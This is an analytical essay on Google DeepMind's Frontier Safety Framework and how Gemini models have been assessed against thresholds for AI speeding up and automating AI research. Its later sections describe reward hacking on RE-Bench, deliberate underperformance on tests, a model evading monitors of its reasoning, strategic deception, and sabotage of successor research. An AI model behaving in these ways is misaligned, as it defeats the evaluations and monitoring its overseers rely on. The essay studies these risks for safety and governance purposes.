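| RAND level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
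|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights stay on guarded servers, and the company logs all sensitive access |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, behind two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
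| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside network connection, eight independent layers |

While the imagined model is at the acceleration level, the security Google recommends, RAND's level 3, would protect it against criminals and insiders. RAND did not design that level to stop capable states, yet the argument from theft is strongest for states because they could do the most with a stolen model.

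Level 4 is meant to protect against states, but only against their routine operations, the kind a leading intelligence agency could run more than 100 times a year. A government that knew a model could automate AI research would presumably give stealing it a higher priority than that. The post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* objects that Google's planning stops at level 4, even for full automation. Google could reply that RAND judged level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. That is a good reason not to promise level 5 right away, but it doesn't justify failing to plan for it, because RAND also warned that some of the work may take years.

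One of the level 4 measures limits how fast data can leave the hardware around the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte a second, a thief who got past every other defence would still need about 23 days to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such a limit would barely affect legitimate use, while others expected it to do severe harm.

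The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. In a laboratory where hundreds of people experiment on the newest model, the cut would slow down the research that the company most wants to speed up. If that research were fully automated, fewer people would need access, but copies of the model would need it instead, and each copy would be in much the same position as an employee with access. Google conceded in version 3.0 that RAND had not designed its scale for the AI research thresholds.

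In version 3.1, Google raised its recommendation for misuse CCLs from level 2 to a new "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND's level 3 is meant to stop largely the same attackers. This change narrowed the gap between AI research and the other domains, though Google still recommends more security at the acceleration level, such as measures that prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone.

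According to the post *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the leading AI companies are already at roughly RAND level 3. Outsiders cannot easily check that estimate, but if it is right for Google, a model that reached the acceleration level would need little new security.

### Why workflows count against stronger security

In version 3.0, Google added a reason for stopping at level 3. It expects acceleration to come from models built into workflows, so it thinks stolen weights alone would be less useful. A thief who stole such a model's weights would not get the software that assigns its tasks, the systems that run its experiments, or the habits of the people who check its results. Google thinks this counts against security measures that would greatly slow innovation.

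The workflow argument is plausible for a model that needs a lot of help, but it weakens as models improve. A model good enough to speed up AI research is probably good at writing software, so a thief could use it to rebuild much of what was missing. A model at the automation level could do this without skilled researchers. Google does not use the workflow argument at that level.

If workflows are so valuable, they also need protection. Google's security recommendations are mostly about weights, which are large and therefore slow to copy. Know-how is much easier to leak or steal. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that some research insights fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so computer security alone cannot contain them. The same is presumably true of a workflow for organising a thousand AI researchers.

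### Why Google leaves level 4 to the whole field

In every version since 2.0, Google has said that the frontier AI field "as a whole" must adopt level 4. It believes its security recommendations will have little social value unless the other leading companies follow them.

An invented example shows the reasoning. Three companies have equally capable models, and each has a 30% chance of having its weights stolen this year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is about 66%. If Google alone spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 5%, that chance falls only to 53%. If all three companies do the same, it falls to 14%. By acting alone, Google would bear the full cost and slow its own research, while a thief could still target the other two companies.

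But the example assumes that the three models are equally good. One company will reach the automation level first, and for a while its model may be the only one at that level. If that company is Google, cutting its own risk from 30% to 5% cuts the world's risk by the same amount. So the case for waiting for the rest of the field is weakest when a model first crosses the threshold, which is also when a thief would gain the most.

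### Safety cases and use inside Google

Under version 2.0, Google needed an approved safety case before "general availability", meaning a public release for production use without significant restrictions. If a model reached a threshold, Google could still have run thousands of copies of it in its own laboratories, or given it to selected customers, without a safety case.

This rule suited biological weapons better than AI research. A model that can help a terrorist becomes more dangerous when people outside the company can use it, so it makes sense to tie a check to release. A model that automates AI research can be used for its most important work inside the company, so any sabotage or runaway acceleration would start there. Google might also have commercial reasons to keep such a model to itself for months, and a check tied to release would then come very late.

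In version 1.0, one of Google's deployment tiers included automated monitoring of large internal deployments. In version 3.0, Google added internal use to the rule for the research levels, requiring an approved safety case before any "large scale" internal deployment of a model that had reached one of them. In version 3.1, it replaced "large scale" with "high-risk". The glossary gives building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research as two examples of high-risk use.

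The new test seems better because it covers a small deployment that could do enormous damage, such as ten copies rewriting the system that controls access to the weights. The old wording fits a deployment that is large but not especially dangerous, such as 50,000 employees using the model to summarise meetings. However, the new test is harder to apply, because risk is a matter of judgment, whereas anyone can count copies. Google does not say, for instance, whether a researcher who has the model write half the code for an experiment is using it to automate AI research.

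Safeguards for the imagined model might include monitoring, audits, limits on what it can access, and further training to align its behaviour with Google's intentions. The safety case would have to show that these safeguards were strong enough. For example, Google might hide a hundred attempts at sabotage in ordinary research tasks and report how many the monitors caught. It could also include evidence about the model's propensities, meaning how often it attempts sabotage when it has the chance.

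When Google assesses a misuse risk, it may consider whether another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. Google does not list this factor for the safeguards at the AI research levels. The omission makes sense because another company's poorly guarded model would not stop Gemini from sabotaging Google's research.

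The timing of the safety case is less satisfactory. At the acceleration level, Google has to write one only after use of the model has sped up research, as explained earlier. The automation level depends on what the model is able to do, so Google could write the safety case before the first copy starts work. But it would have to know that the model had reached the level, and it promises a full assessment of a new model only before the first external release. Google says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", and it may well test earlier, but version 3.1 doesn't clearly require it to test a new model against the automation level before using it for AI research.

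Google could close this gap by promising the same full assessment before the first high-risk internal deployment. This would take some time early on for each model, but Google would run the same tests before release anyway.

### When Google would stop

Suppose the imagined model reaches the automation level while Google's security is still at level 3 and nobody has finished a safety case. Under version 1.0, Google "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. Because it could add protocols instead, Google had never strictly promised to stop, but it had promised the intended result, that no model would reach a CCL without suitable security.

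In version 2.0, Google wrote only that its response plan "may involve" a pause if the available safeguards were not good enough. This wording did not commit Google to pausing.

Google does not mention a pause in version 3.0 or 3.1. It lists conditions under which it will accept the risk of a model that has reached a research CCL. One condition, on deployment safeguards, applies to external release and to the kinds of internal use described above, but "not further development". The other, on the security of the weights, has no such exemption. Under version 3.1, Google could keep training the imagined model without a safety case but could not release it or put it to high-risk use. It also could not call the risk of further training acceptable unless it decided that its existing security was adequate.

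It makes sense to exempt development from the deployment condition. Many safeguards are built through training, so a company that had to stop training until they worked could never finish them. But training can also make a model more capable, and Google sets no limit on how far development may go before the safeguards are adequate.

The exemption for development matters less at the automation level, because the model would be doing much of the development. Further training by Google's engineers is development, but a model that runs the training of its own successor is doing automated AI research, which Google classes as high-risk internal deployment and which needs a safety case. Google's wording therefore suggests, though it does not say explicitly, that the exemption would not let an unreviewed model at this level build the next one.

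In version 3.0, Google said it would accept the risk of such a model "if, for example," the conditions held, which left room to accept it for reasons the framework did not mention. Google deleted "for example" in version 3.1, so the conditions now look like requirements. This is an improvement, though Google left it out of its change log.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is more critical of the trend. It lists Google DeepMind among four companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approach dangerous thresholds, and recommends that it "reverse the backsliding". The criticism is fair if the comparison is between "would" in 2024 and the absence of any pause today. In Google's defence, its first promise had an alternative, the current rule for internal use is stricter than anything in version 2.0, and a company can decline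 to deploy a model without calling that a pause.

The index notes that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause in frontier development. It adds that every such call from the leading companies depends on the others stopping at the same time, on terms everyone can verify, and none has offered to stop first.

### The exceptions for security

Google calls its security levels recommendations, and it has several ways to accept less. Under version 3.1 the imagined model meets the security condition if any of these holds:

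- The protection of its weights reaches the recommended level.
- Google otherwise judges the protection adequate, for example because existing measures match or exceed those on other models with similar abilities or risks.
- Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

Google seems unlikely to use the last of these for a model that could automate AI research. The comparison with other models is what matters. If a rival guards a similar model at level 2, Google could decide that level 2 is adequate for its own. If the rival follows the same rule, it can cite Google's decision to justify its own, and both companies would meet their own standards with protection well below level 4.

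The exception follows the same logic as the example of the three companies. Expensive protection achieves little if a thief can take an equivalent model from somewhere else. That is often true, but the exception would be safer if it applied only when the other model was already publicly available, because Google's security could not then stop the ability from spreading. If a rival's model is poorly guarded, it may not have been stolen yet, and good security at Google still leaves thieves with one fewer target.

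In version 2.0, Google said that its adoption of the whole set of protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. A reader could take this to mean that Google might abandon the framework if its competitors ignored it. Google dropped the sentence in version 3.0 and kept the milder claim that its safeguards protect society only if others provide similar protection. Its commitment is therefore firmer than it was in early 2025, although it still depends partly on competitors' behaviour because of the security exception.

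In version 3.1 Google also added the words "based on mitigations already in place" to the exception. The added words may only clarify what the exception already meant, but they show more clearly how a model could cross a research threshold without any change to its security.

### Who decides, and who checks

In version 2.0, Google named three bodies that might approve a response plan: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Since version 3.0, Google has assigned the decision to deploy to "the appropriate governance function". In version 3.1, Google added a one-paragraph section on governance, which says that responsibilities are clearly defined but doesn't specify them.

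The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, whose author works at GovAI, an AI governance research group, calls this section thin. Google does not say who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The Future of Life Institute also says it is unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment independently of its executives, and recommends an executive risk officer and an independent audit. The seven experts on the institute's review panel gave Google DeepMind's safety framework a C, OpenAI's a C+ and Anthropic's a B-.

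Google named three councils in 2025, and outsiders now have less information than they did then about whether a safety team could stop the imagined model from being put to work. Google may well have detailed internal rules, and a published chart of committees could soon be wrong because large companies reorganise often.

The GovAI author's other main complaint is about outside accountability. Google says it will involve external experts "as needed", but not when, in what role, or with what information. Anthropic, by contrast, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Google's strongest defense is confidentiality, since a serious review of the research levels would need its unreleased methods and its record of internal progress, which are among its most valuable secrets. That is a reason to choose reviewers carefully and restrict what they publish,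 but it does not explain why Google cannot say when it will involve them.

If a model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities. Google judges whether its safeguards have dealt with the risk, so a model could reach the automation level without any government hearing of it. In version 1.0, Google was exploring whether to alert outside bodies earlier, when a model crossed an evaluation threshold.

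Google also has discretion over how it meets the security levels. In its comparison of company frameworks, the Future of Life Institute objected that version 3.0 does not specify the measures behind each RAND level. Google's reason is that it expects the measures to change as the field learns. It adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of measures, and its footnotes give only broad examples, such as hardening infrastructure or isolating the weights. This makes engineering sense because attackers change their methods and a fixed list would soon be out of date. But it also means that nobody outside Google can tell whether the company has reached level 3. An independent auditor could confirm this without publishing the details, which would also answer the objection about secrecy.

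Google promises to review, at least once a year, whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. Its own governance bodies look at the result, but Google does not promise to publish what they find.

### What the law adds

Google's framework began as a voluntary commitment, but Google now also has legal duties on the same subject. The GovAI author says that version 3.1 makes it easier to see how Google implements some of its regulatory obligations. Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, and under California's SB 53. Google appears to use one framework for both its voluntary commitments and its legal duties, which the author tentatively welcomes. A company with two documents could keep its ambitious promises separate from its enforceable ones.

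The EU code requires more than Google's framework on at least one point. According to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories must apply appropriate safety measures "along the entire model lifecycle" so that systemic risks stay acceptable. Google's deployment condition does not cover further development. The two may be compatible, since the code requires only "appropriate" measures at each stage, and Google says it applies some safeguards throughout development. But a regulator could reasonably ask what safeguards apply to an automation-level model before deployment.

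The code also requires signatories to name the attackers that their security should stop, and then to implement security that meets that goal. Google's use of the RAND scale largely meets the first requirement. The exceptions are harder to reconcile with the second, because a comparison with other companies' models does not show that Google's security would stop the attackers it named.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act centers on disclosure. Disclosure would help with several of the gaps above, but it cannot by itself strengthen a weak rule. A company that writes its own exceptions and follows them may be open about a decision that leaves the weights poorly guarded.

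Complying with the law may not reduce risks enough. METR (2025) published a model safety framework for companies, based mainly on the EU code and partly on the California act, but said that it did not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

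## How Gemini models have been tested against the thresholds

In October 2026, Google concluded that AI had not significantly sped up its research from end to end and that people still did an important part of the work. Based on those findings, Gemini 4 Argon has reached neither the acceleration level nor the automation level.

### The verdict on Gemini 4 Argon

The acceleration level requires AI progress to have sped up substantially, so a finding of no significant acceleration rules it out. The automation level requires a model that can do all of a research team's work. Google found that people are still key to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training runs go wrong, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news article about the safety report. Argon also solved only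 about half of the tasks in an internal Google DeepMind test. Google rated the risk from AI speeding up AI research as low for now.

Google found that Argon, without safeguards, might be approaching other thresholds. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes the list from Google's summary: one threshold for cyber attacks, one for biological weapons information, and the stealth and situational awareness TCL. The list includes neither research level. The biological and cyber findings come from separate tests and don't show what Argon can do in AI research. Google very probably made all of these judgments under version 3.1 of the framework, for the reasons given earlier.

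Google judged Argon by looking at its own research as well as test scores. It surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists, examined its code records, and checked whether its models had been improving faster than before.

The code records cover pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. According to iXBT, staff handed 7.5% of them entirely to an AI agent in April and 11.9% in September, and people still had to edit about 88% of changes. If the fully delegated changes were typical and took no human time, coding would be about 1.14 times as fast (1 divided by 0.881). The actual gain from those changes must be smaller because a person checks every change before release, but AI also saves time on many of the changes that people edit.

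AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code but completes only about an eighth of the jobs by itself, so the first figure alone may overstate how close the automation level is. If the share of jobs delegated to AI kept rising at the same rate, it would pass half around the start of 2028, but this projection rests on only two data points.

### What the capability index can and cannot rule out

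To see whether progress had sped up, Google used an index that combines 92 tests of its Gemini models. The index has risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference is not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it.

Google's data are consistent with no acceleration, but also with a 1.6x acceleration, which many people would call substantial. The measured increase was 0.027 points a month, over an old rate of 0.091. Because this increase was not statistically significant, the range of increases that fit the data includes zero, assuming Google used the usual 95% standard. If that range is symmetric, it also reaches at least 0.054, which would make the new rate 0.145, or 1.6 times the old one. This calculation treats the old rate as exactly known, which makes the range look narrower than it is.

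"No significant acceleration" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that any acceleration is small, or that the data are too noisy to show it. The index better supports the second meaning. The case that any acceleration is small rests more on the other evidence, especially how much of the work people still do.

The starting date also matters because Google's engineers were already using AI heavily before April 2026. A comparison with the months just before then shows whether AI's contribution has grown recently, but it would miss any speed-up that AI had already caused.

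Argon scored above the index's trend. Google attributed this to more investment and computing power, not to help from AI. The distinction matters because the definition counts only acceleration that results from using a model. Google's explanation is plausible, but it also keeps Google below the threshold, and outsiders would need the underlying figures to check it.

### Bolder claims from inside Google

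Google co-founder Sergey Brin described the same work more dramatically in the week the company opened Argon to the public. According to iXBT, he said Google was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models already helping to create their next version. He cited the smaller Flash models released before Argon as evidence. Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on recursive self-improvement, wrote that the process speeds up when a team refining the model asks for a quota of Argon instead of raw chips.

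Jain's remark describes a choice between extra thinking and extra experiments. A team that prefers Argon to more chips must believe that thinking is currently scarcer than experiments. If many teams made that choice, it would be some evidence that a shortage of chips isn't yet what holds research back. One team's preference is much weaker evidence, particularly if it already had plenty of chips.

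Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the effect when he made a similar claim about self-improvement in November, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). He also credited investments and bets the company had made six or seven months earlier, and insisted that there had been no sudden change, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* (2026).

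These statements are compatible with the Argon report. A model can help to build its successor every day while the whole process runs only slightly faster. Where they pull in different directions, the report deserves more weight, since it at least contains measurements, and executives promoting a new model have an obvious reason to describe it generously. (A company also has a reason to play down acceleration in a safety report, where a positive finding would bring new duties.)

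Google calls its new study of research automation a "holistic assessment", meaning an overall judgment based on many kinds of evidence. Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that this approach works if a company has a strong safety culture and keeps to the spirit of its rules, but fails completely if the people in charge only want to look safe. He thinks the leading laboratories' practical decisions have seemed reasonable so far, but complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything."

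His complaint applies especially to the acceleration level, because the definition contains no number. Readers can't tell from it whether Google would have judged the level reached if agents had handled 40% of pull requests, or if the index had risen twice as fast. Google could have named such figures before gathering the evidence, even as rough guides, and still kept room for judgment.

### The record since 2025

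Google judged its 2025 models mainly by a benchmark called RE-Bench. The table puts those assessments beside the one for Argon.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework version | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Very probably 3.1 |
| Main evidence | RE-Bench | RE-Bench | RE-Bench | Google's own research record, a survey and an internal test |
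| Result | 0.73 | 0.96 | About double the 2.5 models on two tasks, similar on the rest | About half of the internal tasks solved |
| Human comparison | A human-written solution scores 1 | Same scale; behind human experts overall | Same scale | People still edit about 88% of code changes |
| Alert threshold | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed; "substantially below" | Neither level among those Argon might be approaching |
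| Acceleration level | Not reached | "Likely no" | Not reached | No significant end-to-end acceleration |
| Automation level | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | People remain involved |

The 0.73 in the first column is for a March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the May version was significantly better at code, but Google did not rerun the AI research tests. It judged from the March results that the May version was unlikely to reach the research levels. It repeated some cyber tests because the March version had crossed an alert threshold for cyber capabilities.

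Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that Google published the first of these verdicts weeks after releasing the model, in a safety document that an AI governance expert called "meager". The Argon report runs to 217 pages. Mowshowitz welcomed the length but found the report frustrating, because it often gave scores without enough information to tell what they meant. On the internal test, for example, solving half of the tasks could be a modest result or an alarming one, depending on what the tasks are and how well Google's own researchers do on them.

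Google released other models between Gemini 3 Pro and Argon, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It describes Argon as a significant step up from previous Gemini models in the areas the framework covers. The verdicts on Gemini 3 Pro are therefore a poor guide to Argon, and Google was right to do a new assessment of Argon.

### How RE-Bench works

RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) is a set of seven machine learning tasks that Wijk and colleagues published in 2024. Each takes a skilled person several hours. In one, the model being tested must write a faster version of a program that trains a language model. In another, it must run small experiments and predict which settings will work best in a much larger one. In a third, it must build a working language model without some of the usual mathematical operations.

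Google leaves out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access, which it withholds for security reasons. For the remaining five, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro as follows:

1. The model receives a task, a computer on which to run code, and a working but poor solution to improve. It operates through METR's standard scaffold, with minimal changes.
2. It gets up to two hours per attempt, and Google runs 24 attempts at each task.
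3. A scoring program measures the result. The poor starting solution counts as 0 and a carefully written human solution as 1. A model that beats the human solution scores more than 1.
4. Google draws 16 of the 24 attempts at random and keeps the best score among them. Sixteen attempts of two hours add up to a time budget of 32 hours.
5. It repeats the draw many times to see how much the best score varies, which gives a 95% confidence interval.
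6. It combines the results for the five tasks into an overall score.

The prediction task is an exception to step 4. Google averages all the attempts on this task because the model can't see its score and so couldn't pick out the best attempt.

A score of 1 represents one good solution prepared in advance, not the performance of human experts. Wijk and colleagues measured that separately by having 61 experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each. A budget of 32 hours corresponds to the best of four such attempts, which can score higher than the prepared solution. This explains how Deep Think could score 0.96 while, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), it "still lags human performance overall".

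The model and the experts each get 32 hours, but the model spreads its time over 16 short attempts and the experts spread theirs over four long ones. Short attempts suit a model that works fast but gets off track in long projects, so the test probably shows the model close to its best. That is appropriate for a safety test, where underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it.

### What a score of 0.96 shows

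Deep Think's score of 0.96 means that, when given 32 hours per task and allowed to keep its best work, the model came very close on average to a strong human-written solution. The score does not measure how much of a researcher's job the model could do.

An average of 0.96 can hide large differences between tasks. A hypothetical model that scored 1.8, 1.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on the five tasks would have the same average, but it would be far better than the prepared solution at two tasks and nearly useless at another. Deep Think's scores were also uneven, since Google reported that it made progress on some tasks but struggled significantly with others. The automation level requires a model that can take over all of a team's work, and a model with such uneven results can't do that.

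Keeping the best attempt also makes the model look more reliable than it is. If it has a 10% chance of finding a good solution in any one attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is about 81%. This is a fair measure if a program can immediately identify the successful attempt, as it can when the aim is to make code run faster. But in much of AI research, nobody can tell which of 16 ideas is good without an expensive experiment.

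The tasks are also easier to start than real research. Google noted that they are simpler for the model than the full range of modern machine learning work because their designers limited the background knowledge needed. They don't require choosing the problem, learning how a large company's systems fit together, or persuading another team to share its chips.

If work resembling RE-Bench takes up 20% of the time in a research project, a model that did it instantly would make the project run 1.25 times as fast. If algorithms supply about 41% of AI progress, as in the earlier calculations, overall progress would be only about 1.1 times as fast. Even a model that was perfect at these tasks might therefore leave a laboratory far short of the 2x in version 2.0.

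In 2025 Google presented AlphaEvolve, an agent built on Gemini that made one key component of Gemini's architecture 23% faster, according to Xataka. The result was useful and impressive, but its effect on total training time was many times smaller. If the component took up 5% of training time, for example, the speedup would shorten the whole run by about 1%.

### Using one test for two thresholds

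RE-Bench is most relevant to the automation level because it measures whether a model can do research tasks by itself. Google has also used it for the acceleration level, arguing that the tasks are a narrow subset of what researchers do, so a model that does badly even on these is unlikely to speed up research as a whole.

The argument is good when scores are low, but a score of 0.96 isn't obviously low. A model could also speed up research in ways that RE-Bench doesn't test, such as helping thousands of engineers with ordinary code or suggesting why experiments failed. Google's wording for Deep Think reflected some of this doubt, with a "No" for the automation level but only a "Likely no" for the acceleration level.

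For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind answered "No" for both the acceleration and automation levels. It said the model had not reached the acceleration level because it had fallen below the alert threshold for automation and so was "not yet capable of substantially accelerating the rate of AI progress." Version 3.0 of the framework refers to what a model "has been used" to do, so, read literally, the answer would almost certainly be "No" for a model Google had only just finished. Google was probably right to apply the older, more useful test of what the model was able to do.

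Its reasoning still has a gap, because a model that can't automate AI research could still accelerate it, as the earlier 95% case showed. Google could reply that the model was below the alert threshold, which is easier to reach than the automation level, but that reply depends on where the alert threshold is set.

The Deep Think model card doesn't give the threshold as a number, but the threshold must be higher than 0.96, because Deep Think's score of 0.96 fell short of it. Gemini 3 Pro then scored about twice as high as the 2.5 models on two of the five tasks and about the same on the others. If, for example, the older models had averaged 0.9, with 0.6 on each of the two tasks that improved, doubling those two scores would raise the average to 1.14. Google called Gemini 3 Pro's overall score "substantially below" the threshold, so the alert may go off only when a model does much better than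 the human-written solution.

A high alert threshold is defensible for judging whether a model could replace a research team, since doing well on short, tidy tasks is much easier. It is less reassuring for the acceleration level, because nobody has shown that a model must be far better than a human expert at five engineering tasks before it can substantially speed up a laboratory's work.

### When Google tests

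Under version 1.0, the three-month rule for fine-tuning would usually have triggered testing before the sixfold rule for effective compute, because effective compute takes about eight months to grow sixfold at the growth rates used earlier.

Since replacing those rules with judgment, the company has tested models at what it calls a regular cadence. It also tests whenever a model's abilities jump unexpectedly because, as Google explained in May 2025, its alert thresholds give enough warning only if abilities grow fairly smoothly between regular tests.

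Deep Think, for example, belongs to the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro but works on several lines of thought in parallel. Google ran a full set of evaluations on it because it judged that Deep Think had "exceptional differences" from the earlier models. The old formula's effective-compute rule alone might have missed the change, because a new way of using a model can raise its abilities with far less than a sixfold increase in training compute.

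It is harder to tell how much Gemini improved at AI research. The published average score on RE-Bench rose from 0.73 for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.96 for Deep Think, an increase of almost a third in about four months. Yet Google DeepMind described Deep Think as performing "broadly similarly" to Gemini 2.5 Pro on the benchmark. Perhaps it was comparing Deep Think with a later version of 2.5 Pro, or the confidence intervals were too wide for the difference to mean much. The average covers only five tasks, so a large gain on one can raise it considerably.

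By November 2025 Google had a more systematic way of spotting such changes. It runs automated benchmarks of coding, reasoning and other general abilities on candidate models, for example when a training run finishes, and uses the results to decide whether a model needs new early warning evaluations. The benchmarks take fewer resources than a full assessment and can be run more often, so Google should quickly notice if a model suddenly becomes much better at coding.

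The weakness is that Google decides what counts as a material change, and outsiders can't check whether it has kept to its schedule. Under version 1.0, they couldn't check the compute figures, which Google didn't publish, but they could at least have seen whether three months had passed.

The speed of Google's releases makes this more pressing. Google followed Argon with three more Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Neon came out on 18 November, weeks after Argon. If these models share Argon's foundational training run, they may count as versions of the same model and not need their own full assessments.

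Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expect full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months, according to iXBT's account of an October 2026 report by Gladstone AI. Forecasts from industry insiders may well prove too early, but if these are even roughly right, an assessment made in October 2026 could be out of date by the following spring.

A new model's release isn't the natural time to check for the acceleration level, since any speed-up may come months later. Google already counts its pull requests and updates its index, so it could publish both every three months, whether or not it had a new model to assess. That would roughly restore the old schedule with little extra work.

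### What outside testers have examined

Google invites outside specialist groups to test its models. The groups design their own methods, and Google's experts compare the findings with the internal results. In 2025 these groups did little testing against the thresholds for AI research and development.

The Deep Think model card describes outside testing for biological and related weapons, cyber attacks and deception, but none for AI research. Google based its conclusions about both AI research levels on its own run of RE-Bench.

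Outside testers studied whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research. Google DeepMind, which does not name them, reports that they asked whether a scheming model working inside the company could cause a catastrophe by secretly spoiling research on its successors. They found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at this than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complicated, multi-step sabotage. They judged it unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe this way by itself, and Google's experts agreed.

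The sabotage testing provides valuable evidence about misalignment, one of the dangers Google associates with AI research, but little evidence about whether the model has reached either threshold. A model could be excellent at research and bad at sabotage, or carry out one small act of sabotage well but be unable to replace any team. The testers also used a slightly earlier version of the model, a difference Google considered immaterial.

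The Argon report has a separate heading for independent external testing in each of its chapters on biological and related weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation, but not in its parts on AI research. This suggests that Google reached its conclusion about AI research mainly on its own, though outside testers may also have examined the subject, since an earlier section covers external testing in general.

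The newer evidence is harder for outsiders to check than RE-Bench results, partly for practical reasons. RE-Bench is public, and any competent group with access to a model and enough chips can run it. But only Google has the records of its pull requests and can survey its senior staff. An outside reviewer would need access inside the company to check how it counted a "fully delegated" change, repeat the statistical test on the index, and interview some junior researchers as well as the 12 senior people. Google could allow this without publishing any trade secrets.

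### Tests that stop telling models apart

A benchmark is saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer be used to tell which is better. On RE-Bench, a model can score above 1 by beating the human-written solution, so the benchmark saturates less suddenly than an exam capped at 100%. But hardware limits how fast code can run, and a test of five short tasks becomes less informative about the rest of research once a model is better than people at most of them.

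Google has already dealt with this problem in cyber security. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's older set, nearly twice as many as the 2.5 models. Google had also prepared a harder set of 13 challenges that simulate whole attacks, and the model solved none of them from beginning to end. Without the harder set, Google would still have known that Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the alert threshold, but it would have had much less evidence that the model was below the CCL.

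For AI research, the Argon report contains two partial answers to the problem of test saturation. Argon succeeded about half the time on the internal test, so better models can still show improvement. Google's evidence about its own research can't saturate in the same way, because the amount of work people still do remains informative until it reaches zero.

Public tests can also end up in a model's training data. Wijk and colleagues published RE-Bench in November 2024, and Deep Think's training data ran to January 2025, so the data might include discussions of the tasks. This would make the model's scores too high. For a test meant to give early warning, overestimating ability is safer than underestimating it, but it could still hide a real improvement between two models if only the older one had been trained on the answers.

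A model can also raise its score by cheating, for example by interfering with the timer when told to make a program faster. Testers had seen this kind of behaviour, called reward hacking, when other models attempted RE-Bench. Google DeepMind therefore checked samples of Deep Think's work, partly by hand and partly with help from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found no invalid experiments, and several of the strong results were creative solutions. Because only samples were checked and a related model helped to sort them, the checks would catch common cheating better than rare or subtle cheating.

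### Models that know they are being tested

More worryingly, a model that recognises a test might make the opposite error likely by doing badly on purpose, so that its developers underestimate it. This matters a great deal for the automation level, where a falsely low score could lead Google to deploy a model without the safety case it needs.

In 2025 Google's best argument that its models weren't failing tests on purpose was that they weren't good enough at this sort of deception. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges that tested its understanding of its own situation and 1 of 4 that tested stealth. Its written reasoning also looked easy to follow. By one automated measure, 99.98% of the transcripts were comprehensible, and by another, 99.85% were informative about the model's output. If the model had planned to fail, that reasoning would probably have shown signs of it.

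Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google thought severe harm was very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and awareness. That argument was reasonable in November 2025, but Google can rely on it less after its stealth finding on Argon.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Argon is much more aware of being tested than earlier Gemini models, and the evidence is mixed on whether this affects its results. He quotes a passage in which Argon reasons that it must not hijack a compiler (a program that turns code into working software) because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. This was good behaviour, but Argon's stated reason was that researchers might catch it, so it is unclear what the model would do if it felt sure that nobody was studying it.

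Mowshowitz reports that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often evade the systems that monitor this reasoning if it has a motive. Evading them makes it perform worse on hard tasks, so it would be more likely to fail at difficult sabotage. But this drop in performance offers little protection against the model deliberately failing a test, because a low score is then the goal.

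Google discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance under a separate heading in the biological weapons part of the Argon report. Its assessment of AI research has no similar heading, though the same chapter contains a broader assessment of Argon's alignment.

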